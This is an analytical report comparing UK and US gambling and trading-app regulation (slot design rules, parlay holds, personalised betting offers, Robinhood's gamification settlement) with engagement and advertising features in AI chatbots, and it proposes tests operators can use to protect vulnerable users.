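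*The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) reviewed experiments on whether near misses make people keep playing, rather than just want to, and found the results inconsistent. In one of the most cited experiments, people played a machine that eventually stopped paying out. Those who had earlier seen near misses on 30% of spins made about 10 bets on average after the payouts stopped, compared with 6 or 7 in groups that had seen them on 15% or 45%. But individual results varied so widely that a few persistent players could have produced the difference. In another well-known study, nine of the 12 near misses came immediately before a win, so players had good reason to take them as a sign that a win was coming. Pisklak and colleagues' own experiments, on pigeons and on people, found no effect.

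Near misses excite people. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, found that 10 of 11 studies linked them to large sweat responses. Whether they prolong play is unsettled, and the Commission's standard on product design has no rule about them.

Reverse withdrawals let customers who had asked to withdraw money from a gambling site cancel the request before the payment went through and gamble with the money again. The feature works on people who have already decided to stop, and the Commission banned it because of the temptation it created. In its standard, the Commission also tells operators to make withdrawals as frictionless as possible.

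### Britain's rules, in order

The rules came in several steps:

- **31 October 2021.** Online slots had to take at least 2.5 seconds per spin. The Commission banned autoplay, features that speed up play, games that run several slots at once, and celebrations of any return equal to or below the stake. Slots also had to show players their time spent and their net win or loss. The ban on reverse withdrawals covered all online gambling.
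- **17 January 2025.** The Gambling Commission's *Updates to RTS effective 17 January 2025* extended most of these rules to other online casino games, with a minimum of 5 seconds per game. Poker between players is exempt from the minimum.
- **9 April 2025.** The government capped stakes on online slots at £5 per spin.
- **21 May 2025.** The cap fell to £2 for people aged 18 to 24.

The stake limits were meant to prevent rapid losses. At 2.5 seconds a spin and a 4.2% hold, a person staking £20 would lose about £1,210 in an hour of continuous play. The £5 limit reduces that to about £302, and the £2 limit to £121. According to the *Government response to consultation* (2024) from DCMS, the ministry responsible for gambling, only 0.06% of more than 70 billion spins had stakes above £5. But industry data suggested that 20% of players staked more than £5 at least once a year. Customers whom operators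 rated as high-risk were overrepresented among high-stakes players, though even they mostly played at low stakes.

*Personal limits and real-time staff alerts to be mandatory* (Evans, 2026) reports that new physical gaming machines will require players to choose limits on time and losses or accept default limits of 20 minutes and £150. Players can raise these to at most 60 minutes and £450, and can't play without limits. *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the Gambling Commission is also banning turbo and slam-stop features on many new machines, but that existing machines are exempt. Harmful designs will therefore stay in use until venues replace the older machines. An AI operator can update its whole product overnight, so it has less excuse for such a delay.

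### What happened after the rules

The Gambling Commission's 2023 *Assessment of online games design changes* examined the 2021 package using operators' data and player surveys. Play became less intense, and a smaller share of sessions were long. Players didn't compensate for slower spins by raising their stakes, and fewer reported playing several slots at once. The Commission found no sizeable shift to other gambling products and no evidence of a shift to unlicensed sites. Ordinary gamblers didn't seem to enjoy the games less.

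However, players were no better at stopping when they had meant to. They already reported high awareness of their time and losses, and this didn't change when games had to display both. These results suggest that AI operators may not fix a compulsive feature by adding a usage counter or a break reminder, which some laws now require.

The assessment couldn't determine whether the rules reduced problem gambling, because the health survey it would have used changed its method between 2018 and 2021. The lack of a result isn't evidence that the rules failed.

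In the Gambling Commission's sample of operators, the total number of spins also rose, from 35.6 billion in the six months before the changes to 36.5 billion in the six months after. Slots were growing more popular, so overall gambling could increase even as sessions became shorter and slower. An AI operator could see the same pattern after removing a feature. If it reports only that conversations got shorter, it may miss that people are having more of them.

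The Gambling Commission acknowledges several weaknesses in the comparison. Many companies had already made some of the changes voluntarily, so players in the "before" period were partly using the new designs. Some companies had also capped stakes, and the pandemic disrupted gambling throughout. In the later surveys, people described the previous 12 months, which could include time before and after the change. There were often too few problem gamblers to analyse separately, although they were the people the rules most needed to protect.

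The stake limits are even harder to assess. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares the first three months of 2026 with the same months of 2025, which came just before the limits took effect.

| Online slots at the largest operators | January–March 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (stakes minus winnings) | £773 million | +12% |
| Spins | 25.1 billion | +7% |
| Average monthly active accounts | 4.8 million | +6% |
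| Sessions | 202 million | +18% |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 8.9 million | −12% |
| Spins per session | 124 | −9% |

Some operators changed how they measure sessions during the year, so the last three rows may reflect new methods as much as new behaviour. The other figures are more reliable. Spins grew about as fast as accounts, so the average account spun about as often as before, but each spin earned operators about 5% more. The limits didn't stop slots from growing. Revenue from all online casino games, including slots, rose 14.8% to £5.7 billion in 2025/26 (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*).

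The limits could still prevent some ruinous losses without visibly changing the total, because they affect only a tiny share of spins. NatCen, which also produced the account data on heavy spenders, is evaluating the stake limits along with other recent reforms. According to *Evaluation update* (Sutcliffe, 2026), it is using interviews, surveys, diaries and operators' data, and the Commission plans to publish a report by the end of 2026. That report should give better evidence on individual players than market totals can.

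### Matching slot features with AI features

Slot machines and chatbots differ most obviously in how speed affects the user. Each spin costs a player money on average, so slowing the game protects the player. A chatbot's next answer may be useful, and delaying it would mostly annoy people. Before applying a slot-machine rule, an operator should ask whether another exchange is likely to leave the user better or worse off.

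The table below labels a match "evidence" if research on users of AI or similar products supports it, and "resemblance" if the argument for it relies on a similar mechanism.

| Slot feature | AI feature | What they have in common | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | Endless generated video | The next round starts unless the user stops it | Some evidence from social media, resemblance for generated video |
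| Autoplay | Automatic follow-up questions | The product starts the next round | Mostly resemblance, though some users have noticed it |
| Free game on exit, reverse withdrawal | Obstacles to leaving, such as farewell messages or a hidden cancel button | The product reopens a decision to stop | Evidence for farewell messages in companion apps, resemblance for other obstacles |
| Loss celebrated as a win | Celebrating a streak, praising weak work | The user gets a signal of success without a real gain | Resemblance |
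| Encouragement to chase losses | A streak that resets after a missed day | Stopping means giving up what the user has put in | Resemblance |
| Near miss | A generated picture that is almost right | The user feels close to success and tries again | Resemblance, and the slot evidence is itself disputed |
| Slam stop | A button that generates another answer | The user's own action seems to improve a random result | Resemblance |
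| Encouragement to continue | Notifications | The product prompts use that the person hadn't planned | Resemblance |

Endless video is probably the closest match to autoplay, because both continue unless the person stops them. Allcott and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, suggest that many people use social media more than they would like, but the experiments tested social media use as a whole, not the automatic start of the next video. Britain now requires slot players to press a button for every spin, and a video app could easily copy this by waiting for a tap before playing the next clip.

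Follow-up questions are a weaker match, since the user still has to reply. Some are also necessary, such as asking which country the user lives in when helping with a tax return. The suspicious ones come after the task is finished, when the chatbot offers another list, plan or version that the user didn't request.

The resemblance between image generators and slot machines can mislead. Pisklak and colleagues contrast slots with basketball, where a near miss helps the player improve the next shot. A user who gets an almost perfect picture and rewrites the prompt is like the basketball player, while one who keeps pressing the same button and hoping for a better result is closer to the gambler. An operator can tell the two apart by checking its own data to see whether users change their prompts between attempts.

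Streaks can also help or harm users. A person learning a language may want the pressure of a streak, but someone who talks to a chatbot about loneliness gains nothing from being afraid to miss a day. Products could reasonably let users turn on streaks for tasks where they want to build a habit, and omit them everywhere else. Slot-machine rules offer little help with notifications because they mainly govern what happens once a person is playing.

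### Testing a match before acting on it

An AI operator can get better evidence than the Commission had, because it can run an A/B test. To judge follow-up questions, for example, it could switch off the optional ones for a random group of users and compare the groups on:

- whether people finished what they came to do
- how many messages they sent after finishing
- whether the conversation took longer than they had wanted, according to a short survey the next day
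- total hours of use per person over several months, with the heaviest users counted separately

If people without the questions finish as many tasks in less time and are equally satisfied, the questions were mainly holding users' attention. If they come back to ask for things the questions would have offered, the questions were useful. The operator should decide before the test which results would lead it to remove the feature, because removing it will be harder to accept after seeing engagement fall.

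A rule should also define the feature by what it does. The Commission's ban on features that speed up slots names turbo, quick spin and slam stop, but adds that the list isn't exhaustive, so renaming a feature doesn't make it legal. If a company banned "streaks", its designers might soon propose a daily flame or a plant that dies when neglected. A rule against any display that penalises a missed day would cover all three. The Commission's rules still leave some gaps. Games can no longer show several slots on a split screen, for example, but a player can still open another browser tab.

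## Checking personalised offers against sports-betting practice

A betting app can show each customer different bets and bonuses, whereas a slot machine gives every player the same game. Operators keep several times as much of each dollar staked on some bets as on others, so they have good reason to show the more profitable bets first. An operator that can also predict which customers will accept those bets can raise its revenue without finding new customers or getting anyone to stake more.

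### Why operators promote combined bets

American betting apps heavily promote the parlay, which combines several bets (called legs) and wins only if every leg wins. At standard US odds, a customer stakes $110 to win $100 on an event with an even chance. Half the time the operator pays out $210, including the stake, so on average it pays back $105 of every $110 staked, a hold of 4.5%.

In a parlay, the whole payout from each leg becomes the stake on the next, so the operator takes its 4.5% on every leg. With *n* independent legs, the hold is 1 − (21/22)ⁿ.

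| Legs | Chance of winning | Payout on $10 | Fair payout | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | $19.09 | $20 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | $36.45 | $40 | 8.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | $132.83 | $160 | 17.0% |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | $1,764 | $2,560 | 31.1% |

Someone who stakes $100 a month on single bets loses $4.55 on average. If the app persuades them to put the same $100 on four-leg parlays, their average loss rises to $16.98.

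Customers can check the price of a parlay on four separate games by multiplying the odds for each leg. This doesn't work when the legs come from one game, because they affect each other. Suppose a quarterback has an even chance of throwing three touchdowns, and his team has an even chance of winning. The team usually wins when he throws three, so the chance of both might be 35% instead of 25%. A fair payout on $10 would then be $28.57, and an operator that pays $24 has a hold of 16%. The customer can see that $24 is less than the $36.45 for two unrelated bets, and may know that some reduction is fair. But without a statistical model of the game, they can't tell how much of the reduction is the operator's margin.

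State regulators' figures roughly match the arithmetic. In Illinois, where the Gaming Board reports parlays separately, bookmakers have typically kept 15% to 20% of the money staked on parlays and about 5% of the money staked on single bets. Over the long run in Nevada, they kept around 30% of the money staked on parlay cards, an older paper version, and about 5% of the money staked on all sports bets.

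A high hold doesn't always mean a large loss. Someone who puts $5 on a four-leg parlay for fun loses 85 cents on average, less than the $2.27 average loss on a $50 single bet. The worry is customers who move their usual stakes to parlays without realising that their average loss per dollar has nearly quadrupled.

### How the app steers customers

Betting apps often put ready-made parlays on the home screen, where a customer can place one with a few taps. Some bonuses raise the payout only on bets with a minimum number of legs. Even an unrestricted bonus bet can favour parlays, because the customer typically keeps any winnings but not the stake. A $50 bonus bet is worth $22.73 on average as a single bet at standard odds, but $38.39 as a four-leg parlay. A customer who works this out will sensibly choose the parlay, and may place the next one with their own money.

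In-play betting lets people bet during a game, sometimes on a single pitch or serve, which can be easier to fix than a whole game. Its main effect on losses is to allow more bets. At a 4.5% hold, one $10 bet before the game costs 45 cents on average, while 20 bets of that size during the game cost about $9. In an extreme example from a Pennsylvania lawsuit, plaintiff Christopher Sage placed more than $1,645,000 of bets on FanDuel, almost all during games, and lost more than $133,000, according to Popular Information's *New lawsuit alleges DraftKings and FanDuel are digital heroin*. If those figures are right, FanDuel kept about 8% of Sage's stakes, which is unremarkable, and the loss was so large because Sage bet the same money again and again.

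Early cash-out lets a customer settle a bet before the game ends. Suppose the team in the $110 bet goes ahead and now has an 80% chance of winning. The bet is worth $168, but the operator might offer $155. The customer gives up $13 of the bet's value for certainty, and has money to bet again while the game is still on.

AI assistants make it even easier to put together a bet. In 2025 FanDuel introduced AceAI, which answers questions about players and teams and helps customers build bets, including parlays. Customers can now describe a bet in a sentence instead of searching through menus. But FanDuel earns more from some of the assistant's answers than from others.

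### What research says about harm

In a study of customers of the European operator bwin, in-play betting was linked to gambling problems even after researchers accounted for how much and how widely people gambled. After the same adjustment, most other forms of gambling were only weakly linked to problems, or not at all. This doesn't prove that in-play betting causes problems, since impulsive people may simply prefer it.

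In a trial published in 2025, researchers asked a random half of more than 200 Australian bettors to opt out of direct messages from betting companies for two weeks. Those who opted out placed about 23% fewer bets, spent 39% less and reported 67% fewer short-term harms than the rest. The trial was small and relied on people's own reports. It also tested direct marketing as a whole, so it can't show how much personalisation adds. There is little comparable evidence yet on AI betting assistants.

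### RTM v Bonne Terre

The most detailed public account of how an operator used a vulnerable person's data comes from an English court case. The claimant, known as RTM, gambled with Sky Betting and Gaming, a trading name of Bonne Terre Limited. His lawyer said he lost more than £45,000 over almost ten years (Insurance Journal, 2025). The claim covered roughly 2017 and 2018, when the company emailed him offers an average of twice a day, according to *Gambling with Consent* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025).

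The company held about 500 pieces of behavioural data on each customer and updated them continuously. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes how it used such data to predict behaviour. One model estimated which people who bet before matches would also bet during them, so the marketing team could encourage the most likely ones to do so. Another predicted which bingo players would try side games, and a third identified customers with abnormally high activity for better offers.

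The company also had a system for withholding marketing from people at risk, but it never flagged RTM strongly enough to stop the emails. Meanwhile, the marketing models had identified him as a high-value customer. Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports that, according to the judge, RTM wasn't rich enough to set off the financial triggers even by gambling everything he had. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk.

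In January 2025 the High Court ruled for RTM. Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that he had clicked the consent buttons and had the legal capacity to agree, but held that his consent was invalid because his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely. The profiling and marketing were therefore unlawful. She called the profiling "parasitic", meaning that it had no legal basis of its own, separate from collecting the data and sending the marketing. Several headlines quoted the word, which sounds like an insult without that explanation.

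The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in April 2026 (*RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*, 2026). It held that consent depends on what a person outwardly does and on what the company tells them, not on their state of mind. Otherwise, no company could be sure it had consent, since any customer might have a hidden vulnerability. The court also found the trial unfair, because the judge had decided the case on an argument that RTM hadn't made. Lopez (2026) explains in *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* that the court itself concluded RTM had validly agreed to direct marketing, most likely by ticking a box.

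RTM can still argue that the company used his data unfairly, and a different High Court judge must decide that question. Lord Justice Warby remarked that using someone's data might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that the person's will had been overborne. The remark isn't binding, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises companies that detect signs of vulnerability to document how they responded.

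A negligence claim looks less promising. In November 2026 the Ashton family lost a High Court case against the company that runs Betfair. The court declined to hold that the regulator's code gives gambling companies a duty of care to their customers (Tupikova, 2026, *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair*).

The appeal decided what counts as consent, but not whether Sky Betting's safeguards were adequate. Operators can learn from how those safeguards failed, however the next judge rules. The marketing and safeguarding teams both drew on the same customer's behaviour, but it met only the marketing team's threshold for contacting him.

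### Baltimore and the other American lawsuits

Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel in April 2025 under its consumer protection ordinance. The city alleges that the companies used machine learning and extensive personal data to find and exploit vulnerable bettors, including people with signs of gambling disorder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1427*, the alleged methods were personalised promotions, phone notifications and VIP schemes. No court has found in this case that either company broke the law.

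Evidence that heavy losers received many offers would not be enough to prove the city's central claim, because a model that selects people likely to bet will select many problem gamblers even if nobody intended it to. Company records could show whether staff knew this and whether they could remove those people from campaigns.

Other plaintiffs have since made similar claims. A complaint from April 2026 describes in-play betting and personalised promotions as parts of one coordinated system for increasing customers' losses (Robert King Law Firm, 2026). The Pennsylvania suit accuses the companies of using AI to generate offers from each customer's betting history. Front Office Sports (2026) reports that its second plaintiff, Terry Thompson, lost $1.52 million on FanDuel alone. DraftKings also faces a proposed class action in Boston over AI-targeted promotions, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings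 AI Gambling Promotions Lawsuit* (2026).

After a New York Times investigation of DraftKings, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission told its staff to question the company and survey how every licensed operator uses AI (Tupikova, 2026, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*). ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026) reports that Maine's regulators are monitoring the matter and that DraftKings denies wrongdoing. The Massachusetts survey may be more useful than the lawsuits because it could show how operators across the industry normally use AI.

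### New York's proposed rules

In March 2026, the Gaming Commission in New York, the largest sports-betting market in the United States, published draft rules that would stop operators from using AI to send personalised promotions or suggest bets. Operators could still use AI to look for signs of problem gambling, according to Legal Sports Report's *New York Sports Betting Regulator Proposes Using Biometrics For All Bets*.

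The drafts also list 11 kinds of behaviour that would oblige a sports-betting operator to act. Three depend on large sums:

- depositing more than $10,000 in 24 hours
- depositing more than $100,000 in three months
- betting more than $1 million in three months

The other eight could apply to someone with little money:

- visiting the self-exclusion page at least three times in 30 days without finishing the process
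- starting a second cooling-off period within 45 days of the last one
- raising gambling limits three times in a week without lowering them
- cancelling three withdrawals in 10 days
- spending at least 50% more time in the app than in the previous two weeks
- ending two or more sessions in a week with less than $1 in the account
- ending two or more sessions in a week in which total bets rose each time
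- depositing from more than two sources in 24 hours

The operator would first send the customer information about safer gambling, then require them to watch a video. At the third stage it would suspend the account until the customer had spoken to its head of responsible gaming, and it could close the account if the signs continued. Gaming Intelligence adds that the head of responsible gaming would keep a list of at-risk customers and make sure they received no direct advertising.

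The commission formally proposed two rules on 9 October. One would require operators to use thresholds that New Jersey already applies, and the other would bar them from using AI to customise bonuses or bets (Pearson, 2026, *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*). The AI ban would cover every gambling licensee in the state (Tupikova, 2026, *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers*). New Jersey made its own triggers compulsory later that month (Tupikova, 2026, *New Jersey Makes Online Problem Gambling Triggers Mandatory*). It settled on ten. An earlier draft had at least 12, according to Focus Gaming News' *New Jersey proposes mandatory responsible gaming rules*.

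Campaigners think New York's plan is too weak. A leading advocate told Pearson it was only "the appearance of reform". GamblingHarm.org, in *New York Wants Sportsbooks To Pursue You More Sustainably*, objects that the money thresholds are far too high and that customers can avoid them by switching apps. It also points out that the state takes 51% of operators' revenue from mobile sports betting, so it loses money if people bet less. The criticism of the thresholds is fair. The threshold of $100,000 in deposits over three months is more than the median American household earns in a year, and a system that relied on it would miss someone like RTM. The eight other triggers could catch him, if operators enforce them.

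DraftKings says it already follows the New Jersey thresholds, which suggests that New York's version would add little. Yet the company sent Pearson large numbers of promotions while he was testing its safeguards for problem gamblers, so the AI ban may matter more than the thresholds. Supporters of personalisation say it helps customers find what they want, and a football fan probably does prefer to see football first. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) lists less "choice overload" and fewer customers leaving among the possible benefits of personalisation.

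A ban on AI may also miss some of the offers it is meant to stop. An operator could use a simple fixed rule to send a bonus to everyone who lost more than $200 yesterday. Unless the law defines AI very broadly, it would be safer to ban offers based on losses or signs of distress, whatever software selects the customers.

A separate New York bill could create the opposite problem. According to BillTrack50's summary, it would stop mobile betting companies from using AI both to track gambling habits and to create promotions from them. Taken literally, this could prevent operators from using AI to detect harm. The French regulator worked with researchers in 2015 and 2016 on models that classified online gamblers by risk, and allAfrica reports that they proved highly effective. Losing such tools in order to stop bonuses would be a mistake.

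### Malta's charter and Poland's detection tools

Malta, where many online gambling companies are licensed, chose voluntary guidance. *Malta's AI guidance flags human oversight alongside gambling innovation* (Evans, 2026) reports that the country's gaming and digital innovation authorities published an AI Gaming Charter in September 2026, which emphasises human oversight and is meant to complement EU law. Regulators can revise a charter quickly, and it may help companies that already want to behave well. But because a company can ignore it without penalty, it gives a safety team little support against a marketing team with a revenue target.

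Poland's consumer authority, UOKiK, has built an AI tool that flags potentially unfair clauses in standard contracts, and has worked with EU funding on tools to find dark patterns on websites. These tools can check far more sites than human inspectors can, for example for countdown timers that restart when they reach zero. They are less suited to personalised offers, because a scanner that visits a betting site as a new customer won't detect the bonus that the operator sends to someone who has just lost $500. A regulator needs the operator's records or many realistic test accounts to find such offers.

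### Applying this to chatbot memory and advertising

An operator can use the same prediction to protect a person or to sell to them, so it should ask which team receives each prediction and what that team must do with it. This matters even more for chatbots, because people tell them things that a bookmaker has to guess from betting records.

| What the operator can infer | What a sales team could do | What a safety team could do |
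|---|---|---|
| The user has just lost a job | Advertise high-interest loans | Exclude loan and gambling advertisements |
| The user increasingly chats late at night | Send offers at that hour | Pause offers and notifications overnight |
| The user treats the chatbot as their main confidant | Sell an upgrade during an emotional conversation | Keep sales messages out of such conversations |
| The user keeps hitting a usage limit they set themselves | Offer to raise it | Make raising it wait until the next day |

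Memory makes a chatbot more useful but also riskier. A chatbot that remembers a user's debts can give better budgeting advice, but the operator doesn't have to let its advertising system read that memory. The simplest protection is to store what the chatbot remembers separately from the data used to select advertisements, and to require a specific decision before any data moves between the two.

When OpenAI announced its advertising tests, it said it wouldn't show advertisements near conversations about health or politics. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations on such subjects to choose advertisements. These rules are useful, but they work by topic. Someone who asks for betting tips at 2 a.m. every night may never mention health, and an advertising system could reasonably identify them as an excellent prospect for a bookmaker.

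An operator therefore needs to check whether the user seems vulnerable, as well as what the topic is, before the system chooses an offer. The threshold can be quite low, because a user whom the operator wrongly labels as vulnerable just sees fewer sales messages. Suspending an account or alerting someone to a suspected crisis needs much stronger evidence. For example, a student using a chatbot before exams would easily exceed New York's trigger of 50% more time in the app.

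Such a check also intrudes on privacy, because the operator has to find vulnerable users by analysing conversations that those users may have thought were private. The resulting list would be valuable to any marketing team, so the safety team should keep it and give other systems only an instruction not to send offers. It also shouldn't keep people on the list forever. New Jersey's draft allowed operators to remove a customer after 180 days without a trigger, if a review found no other warning signs.

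Warby's remark about fairness covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew, so avoiding learning about a user's vulnerability may not protect it. A chatbot operator would struggle to claim ignorance if a user had typed "I can't stop gambling" into its product. Courts haven't settled whether telling a chatbot counts as telling the company, but a cautious operator would assume that it does.

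Before launching personalised offers, the operator can test whether its safety system flags vulnerable users. It could take the 1,000 users whom the advertising model rates most likely to respond, and ask trained reviewers to look for signs of vulnerability in a random 200 who have agreed to this. If the reviewers find 20 vulnerable users and the safety system had flagged two of them, it is missing nine in ten of the vulnerable users in the group that will receive the most offers.

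The operator can then run an A/B test of the campaign with and without the users whom the improved safety system flags, to see where the extra revenue comes from. If excluding them barely changes revenue, there is no good reason to include them. If excluding them removes most of the gain, the campaign mainly made money from people in trouble, and the operator shouldn't launch it.

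## Checking prompts to act against investigations of trading apps

Trading apps can increase customers' activity with prompts that, unlike a betting bonus, have almost no monetary value, such as a notification, a list of popular stocks or a few points. Securities regulators call these prompts digital engagement practices and have tested several in randomised trials. An AI assistant prompts its user in much the same way when it offers to buy something or start another task.

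### How a broker earns money without charging commission

Robinhood, the American app that made commission-free trading popular, sends most of its customers' orders to market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell the same shares at slightly different prices. The market maker earns the difference and pays Robinhood part of it, which is called payment for order flow.

Suppose a share costs about $50, the gap is 2 cents, and a customer with $1,000 buys 20 shares and later sells them at an unchanged price. That round trip costs the customer 40 cents, which never appears as a fee, and the market maker might pass 10 cents of it to the broker. A customer who does this once a year barely notices, but one who does it on all 250 trading days loses $100, a tenth of the account, and the broker collects $25.

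Brokers usually earn more from options than from shares. An option is the right to buy or sell shares at a set price until a set date, and it often expires worthless. The gap between buying and selling prices tends to be wider for options, so market makers can pay brokers more for the orders. Brokers also earn interest on margin loans, which customers take out against their investments to make bigger trades. *Game Over*, by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, also lists stock loans and customers' uninvested cash as sources of income.

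The figures below for July to September 2026 come from TMTPost's *Robinhood Q3营收同比增长12%，加密货币交易收入暴跌55%* (2026), a Chinese business site's summary of Robinhood's results.

| Source | Revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Options | $399 million | 28% |
| Event contracts | $173 million | 12% |
| Shares | $121 million | 8% |
| Cryptocurrencies | $120 million | 8% |
| Other transactions | $54 million | 4% |
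| Interest and everything else | $557 million | 39% |

About 61% of revenue therefore depends on customers making transactions. Trades in ordinary shares bring in only a small part of that, so a prompt that moves someone from shares to options may be worth more to Robinhood than one that adds a few share trades. Interest gives the company a different motive, because it grows with the amount customers keep in their accounts and the amount they borrow.

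### The Massachusetts complaint

In December 2020 the office of William Galvin, who oversees securities in Massachusetts as Secretary of the Commonwealth, filed a complaint accusing Robinhood of using game-like features to attract inexperienced investors and encourage them to trade. The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order*, which settled the case in January 2024, reports that the customers' median age was about 31, around half were first-time investors, and the median account held about $240.

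The order lists these features and what Robinhood must do about them for customers in the state:

| Feature | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Digital confetti after a customer's first trade | Banned, with any other celebration tied to how often people trade |
| Free stock revealed by "scratching off" a lottery ticket on the screen | Banned, with other features that mimic games of chance |
| A waiting list on which customers moved up by tapping a picture of a debit card, up to 1,000 times a day | Banned |
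| Notifications sending new customers to lists of popular or fast-moving stocks | Banned |
| The lists themselves, including "100 Most Popular" | Allowed, with a label explaining that they use Robinhood's own data |
| Notifications about price changes in stocks a customer already holds | No specific ban |

Robinhood also had to remove emojis from messages about transactions. One of the banned notifications read "Can't decide which stocks to buy?" and linked to the most popular ones. Robinhood sent it to customers who had just deposited money, many of whom had presumably not yet chosen any stocks.

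According to the order, more than 200 customers who reported no investment experience averaged at least five trades a day, and a few averaged between 58 and 92. Twenty-five of these customers made 125,790 trades in total. That is an alarming amount of trading for beginners, but the 200 were only roughly 0.04% of Robinhood's approximately 486,600 accounts in the state. The order also includes no comparison with similar people who never saw the features, so these customers could have been keen traders who would have used another app anyway.

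### The court fight and the settlement

Massachusetts had adopted a fiduciary rule in 2020 that requires brokers to consider only the customer's interests when they give advice or recommendations. Robinhood sued in 2021 to block the case, arguing that Galvin had no authority to make such a rule. A Superior Court judge agreed in 2022, but the state's highest court reversed that decision in August 2023 and let the case proceed. Robinhood then settled, as Atwood recounts.

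The company paid $7.5 million, accepted the bans and agreed to hire an independent compliance consultant. The consultant had to confirm that the banned features were gone and review how Robinhood used lists and other prompts with inexperienced customers. The fine also covered outages, careless approval of options trading and a 2021 data breach, so other companies can't use it to estimate the penalty for confetti alone. Robinhood had already dropped the confetti and the scratch-off tickets by April 2021.

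Robinhood admitted the facts of the data breach but neither admitted nor denied the rest. In a statement to InvestmentNews (*Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges*, 2024), it rejected the idea that any part of its app was "gamified". It said the order did not find that the features themselves broke the regulations or the fiduciary rule, or that they had a bad influence on customers.

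The order mostly supports Robinhood here. It faults the company for lacking procedures to supervise its prompts, but it does not list the fiduciary rule among the violations or find that the features caused anyone to trade. Atwood quotes the campaign group Better Markets as saying the settlement vindicated the fiduciary rule, but the group was describing the court ruling. However, Robinhood's statement omits that the order classes all of the conduct, including the prompts, under a law against "unethical or dishonest conduct". An operator could reasonably conclude that it needs a record of who reviewed each prompt and why they approved it, even where no rule forbids the prompt.

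### What happened when researchers tested the features

Two securities regulators have run trials that can show cause and effect. *OSC Staff Notice 11-796* (2022) reports the earlier one, which the Ontario Securities Commission designed with the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company. Each of the 2,430 Canadian participants received $10,000 in pretend money to invest in six invented stocks over seven simulated weeks. They earned up to $1.70 in real money, depending on how their investments did. One group received 100 points for every purchase or sale, with 1,200 points worth one cent. Another group saw a list of the three most traded stocks, and a control group had neither feature.

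*Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial, run for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The researchers gave 9,140 people 50p each to invest through a mock app for five minutes, and randomly assigned them to a plain version or one with a single added feature. Participants could also earn money by copying out short codes. Every trade after the initial investment cost 2% of its value, and price movements were unpredictable, so the best strategy was to stop trading and copy codes.

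| Feature tested alone | Trial | Number of trades | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points worth less than a tenth of a cent per trade | Ontario | +39% | No change in diversification |
| List of most traded stocks | Ontario | No significant change | Listed stocks rose from 44% to 50% of the value traded |
| Points and a £10 prize draw | FCA | +12% | Riskiest investments' share of trades rose 2 percentage points |
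| Push notifications | FCA | +11% | Riskiest investments' share of trades rose 3.5 percentage points |
| Leaderboard of top traders | FCA | No significant change | 6% more shares bought |
| Flashing prices | FCA | No significant change | Less attention to information about risk and past returns |

All four features in the FCA trial also reduced the number of codes people copied. The points may have had a bigger effect in Ontario because trading was free there. Flashing prices and the leaderboard raised trading more among people with low financial literacy than among people with high financial literacy, and notifications raised it more among women than men.

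Neither trial closely resembles real investing. Nobody risked savings, and a notification every 15 seconds is far more than any app sends. People in the FCA's control group made 13.6 trades on average when the best number was zero, so the game itself seems to have encouraged trading. None of the features significantly changed what participants earned from trading. The trials show that prompts that are easy to add change behaviour, but not how much money a real customer would lose.

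*Gamification Revisited* (2024), a later Ontario experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, tested social features. People who could copy the trades of a "high performing" investor traded 18% more in the promoted stocks, according to Lexpert's *Ontario Securities Commission report examines impact of gamification on investor behaviour*.

Copying other traders doesn't always make people worse off. The Ontario Securities Commission cites an analysis of 28 million trades on a platform where users could follow one another. Copied trades made money 84% of the time and independent ones 59%. Winning trades gained about 0.18% in both groups, but losing trades lost 0.9% when copied and 0.38% when independent. The average return works out to roughly zero for copied trades and −0.05% for independent ones, so copying did slightly better. A customer who saw only the 84% success rate would still badly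 overestimate the benefit of copying.

### Evidence from real trading

Several studies that Gathergood and colleagues review used records from real brokers. Moss (2022) found that notifications about price moves of 5% or more raised trading on Robinhood by 25% immediately after people received them. Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam (2022) found that notifications led people to trade with more borrowed money, especially younger, male and less experienced investors.

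The evidence against celebrations is weaker than the evidence against price alerts. In an experiment by Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican (2021), badges and celebratory messages were associated with 5.2% more trading, while Broihanne (2023) found that confetti and encouraging messages didn't affect risk-taking. Yet Massachusetts banned celebrations, the better-known feature, but not price alerts. A company that reviews its product by looking for features like confetti could also miss prompts with stronger evidence against them.

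Brad Barber, Xing Huang, Terrance Odean and Christopher Schwarz studied what happened after Robinhood users crowded into the same stocks. The stocks that users bought most heavily each day returned an average of 4.7% less over the next 20 days than would be normal given the wider market. During Robinhood outages, trading fell most in the stocks attracting the most attention. The 4.7% measures the stocks' returns, not the customers', so people who bought early or sold within hours may still have made money.

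A ranked list seems to matter less to experienced investors. At two German banks, prominently displaying the day's "top movers" had no apparent effect on the returns of investors, who were 45 years old on average and had been investing for nine years.

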